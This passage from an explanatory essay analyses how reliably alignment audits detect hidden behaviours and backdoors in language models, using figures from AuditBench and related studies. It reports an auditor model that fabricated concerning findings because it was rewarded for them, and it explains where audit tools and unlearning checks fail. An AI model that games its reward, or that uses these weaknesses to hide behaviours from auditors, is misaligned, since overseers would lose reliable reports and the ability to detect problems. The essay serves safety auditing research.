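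SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, though this may be partly because of how the agent used them. The SAE tool showed the agent only the latents active on 50 general prompts at one layer, and discarded positions where the latents did not share a theme. Those prompts would probably not have set off a behaviour with an unusual trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. Agents underused some tools, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't form the right hypothesis from the evidence. The probability of detection therefore depends on the whole audit, including whoever interprets the results, and can't be estimated from the tool's accuracy alone.

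Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. The method needs an earlier version of the model, and it would not reveal a hazard that both versions share.

The same study gives a good reason to look inside a model that has passed a behavioural test. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check the result by testing whether it can still answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap tested such methods on knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on the questions would not have revealed this.

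### Success in a game is not quite detection

AuditBench's agent starts from the premise that every model has a hidden behaviour, so it always guesses and never declares a model clean. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and might stop early or raise the alarm about something harmless. But they might also correctly conclude that something is wrong without identifying it, which AuditBench would count as a failure. The 35.5% and 58.0% are therefore only rough guides to d and provide no estimate of f.

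*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports both quantities for a different task, identifying models fine-tuned for harmful purposes. Its auditing agent detected 56.2% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a model had a 10% chance of being one of them before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to 4.7%.

Developers can raise the measured d by making an auditor more suspicious, but this also raises f. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for findings that sounded concerning, and it learned to make them up. They had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare. When these made up half of the training examples, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 on a measure of how well it avoided false alarms. It also scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger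 Claude Opus 4.6.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between flaws. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, ten independent runs have a 99.9% chance of finding it. But if the audit always finds the same half of the flaws and never finds the rest, ten runs are no better than one. AuditBench's results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also had summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The agent's average success rate across all behaviours was lower with Petri, but an auditor who tried both approaches would have a better chance of finding either behaviour.

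### Certifying recall from known flaws

A search's recall is the share of all relevant items that it finds. For an audit looking for flaws, this is the detection probability averaged over the flaws it might face. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that a small number of missed items doesn't guarantee good recall. If 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit certifies that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, recall could still be as low as 50%. They show how to certify recall by sampling both the selected and the excluded items, but this takes a lot of sampling when relevant items are rare. They suggest that an audit based on known positives may be more useful in such cases.

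For an AI audit, the known positives would be flaws whose presence the researchers have confirmed. Suppose they have m of these, drawn independently from the kinds of flaw that the audit is meant to find. If the true recall is R, the chance of finding all m is R^m. An audit that does find them all can therefore certify, with 95% confidence, a recall of at least

R = 0.05^(1/m).

The rule of three applies again, so the share of flaws missed is at most about 3/m. Finding 14 out of 14 flaws would certify a recall of at least 81%, 59 out of 59 at least 95%, and 299 out of 299 at least 99%. This takes far fewer tests than the hundreds of thousands of random latents needed to find one of ten hazards, because every test contains a flaw to find.

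The certificate holds only if the researchers fix the procedure before they see the results. Otherwise, they may tune it to the flaws used to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered 6 of the 14 behaviours, so only the other 8 behaviours provide a fully independent test. The flaws must also be separate draws. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools (16 on each of 56 models), but repeating a run on the same model gives no information about other flaws, so a perfect score in all 896 would still be evidence from only 14 behaviours.

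The hardest condition to meet is that the known flaws must resemble the unknown ones. A recall of 95% on planted flaws applies to natural flaws only if both kinds are about equally easy to find.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers can partly test this by withholding some kinds of flaw while they develop a method. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, tested a detector this way that reads a model's internal activations to recognise attacks as they happen. They collected 40 published attack methods, five in each of eight categories. The detector caught 81.1% of attacks by methods absent from its training data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.70%. When they withheld an entire category, it still caught 78.1%.

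This is good evidence that detection can extend to unfamiliar cases. But Guo and colleagues chose attacks that were already published, and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. An attack under way may also be easier to detect than an inactive hidden mechanism. Rosu and Wang also found that what an auditor learned from models whose hidden behaviours came from written instructions transferred to AuditBench's models, whose behaviours came from fine-tuning.

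AuditBench shows how a tool's success rate on one group of models can fail to carry over to another. Its best tool succeeded on about 85% of runs with models trained on documents. If the tool's overall success rate of 58.0% gives every model equal weight, it succeeded on only about 31% of runs with models trained on demonstrations. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were planted. If we treat success as detection, someone who had tested only the first group would conclude that a clean result lowers a 10% chance of a hazard to 1.7%. For the second group, the correct figure would be 7.1%.

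Planted flaws may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves obvious signs of that subject in its activations, in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that a form of overfitting is the cause. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these signs, but the researchers could not rule out other remaining problems. A hazard that arose gradually during ordinary training might leave no such signs.

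Researchers also tend to choose flaws that are easy to demonstrate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) tested a new detection method on AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The test included only models that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model did. Only 7 of 13 models met these criteria, and the method worked on all 7.

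The check was reasonable, since a method shouldn't be faulted for missing a behaviour that isn't there, and the researchers set the criteria in advance. Still, finding 7 out of 7 establishes only that recall is at least 65%, and only for behaviours strong enough to pass the check. A natural flaw that appeared once in a million prompts, with no known trigger, would not have been included.

The clearest comparison between planted and natural problems comes from medicine. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had a language model audit 32 models that predict patients' outcomes. The researchers trained these models on real trial data and planted three kinds of error in their outputs. The auditor, which could see only the predictions, found the planted errors in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that did not hold up when the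 researchers checked the models. Some of its reports were of unexpected relationships that nobody had planted, and these held in later patients no more often than relationships found by a routine statistical scan. Clinical models are very different from language models, and an unexpected relationship isn't necessarily a flaw. But anyone who saw only the 96% figure would have trusted the auditor's other findings far too much.

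Planted flaws are useful partly because researchers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the right answers, which they rarely know for natural flaws. Planted flaws also aren't easier to find in every respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, whereas a model might reveal a natural flaw as soon as somebody asked the right question. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a planted behaviour may rely on much the same functions as a natural one.

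Tools tested on planted flaws have also helped with natural ones. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. However, they already knew about the behaviour and used the NLA to find its cause, whereas an audit for an unknown hazard has to find the behaviour too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

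Auditors who doubt the resemblance can put a number on their doubt. Suppose that a share w of natural flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, on which the audit's detection probability is d, and that nothing is known about the rest. The overall detection probability then lies between

w × d and w × d + (1 − w),

which are worst-case bounds like those for the unexamined latents. If d is 80% and w is one half, the range is 40% to 90%. With no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a hazard to somewhere between 6.3% and 1.1%.
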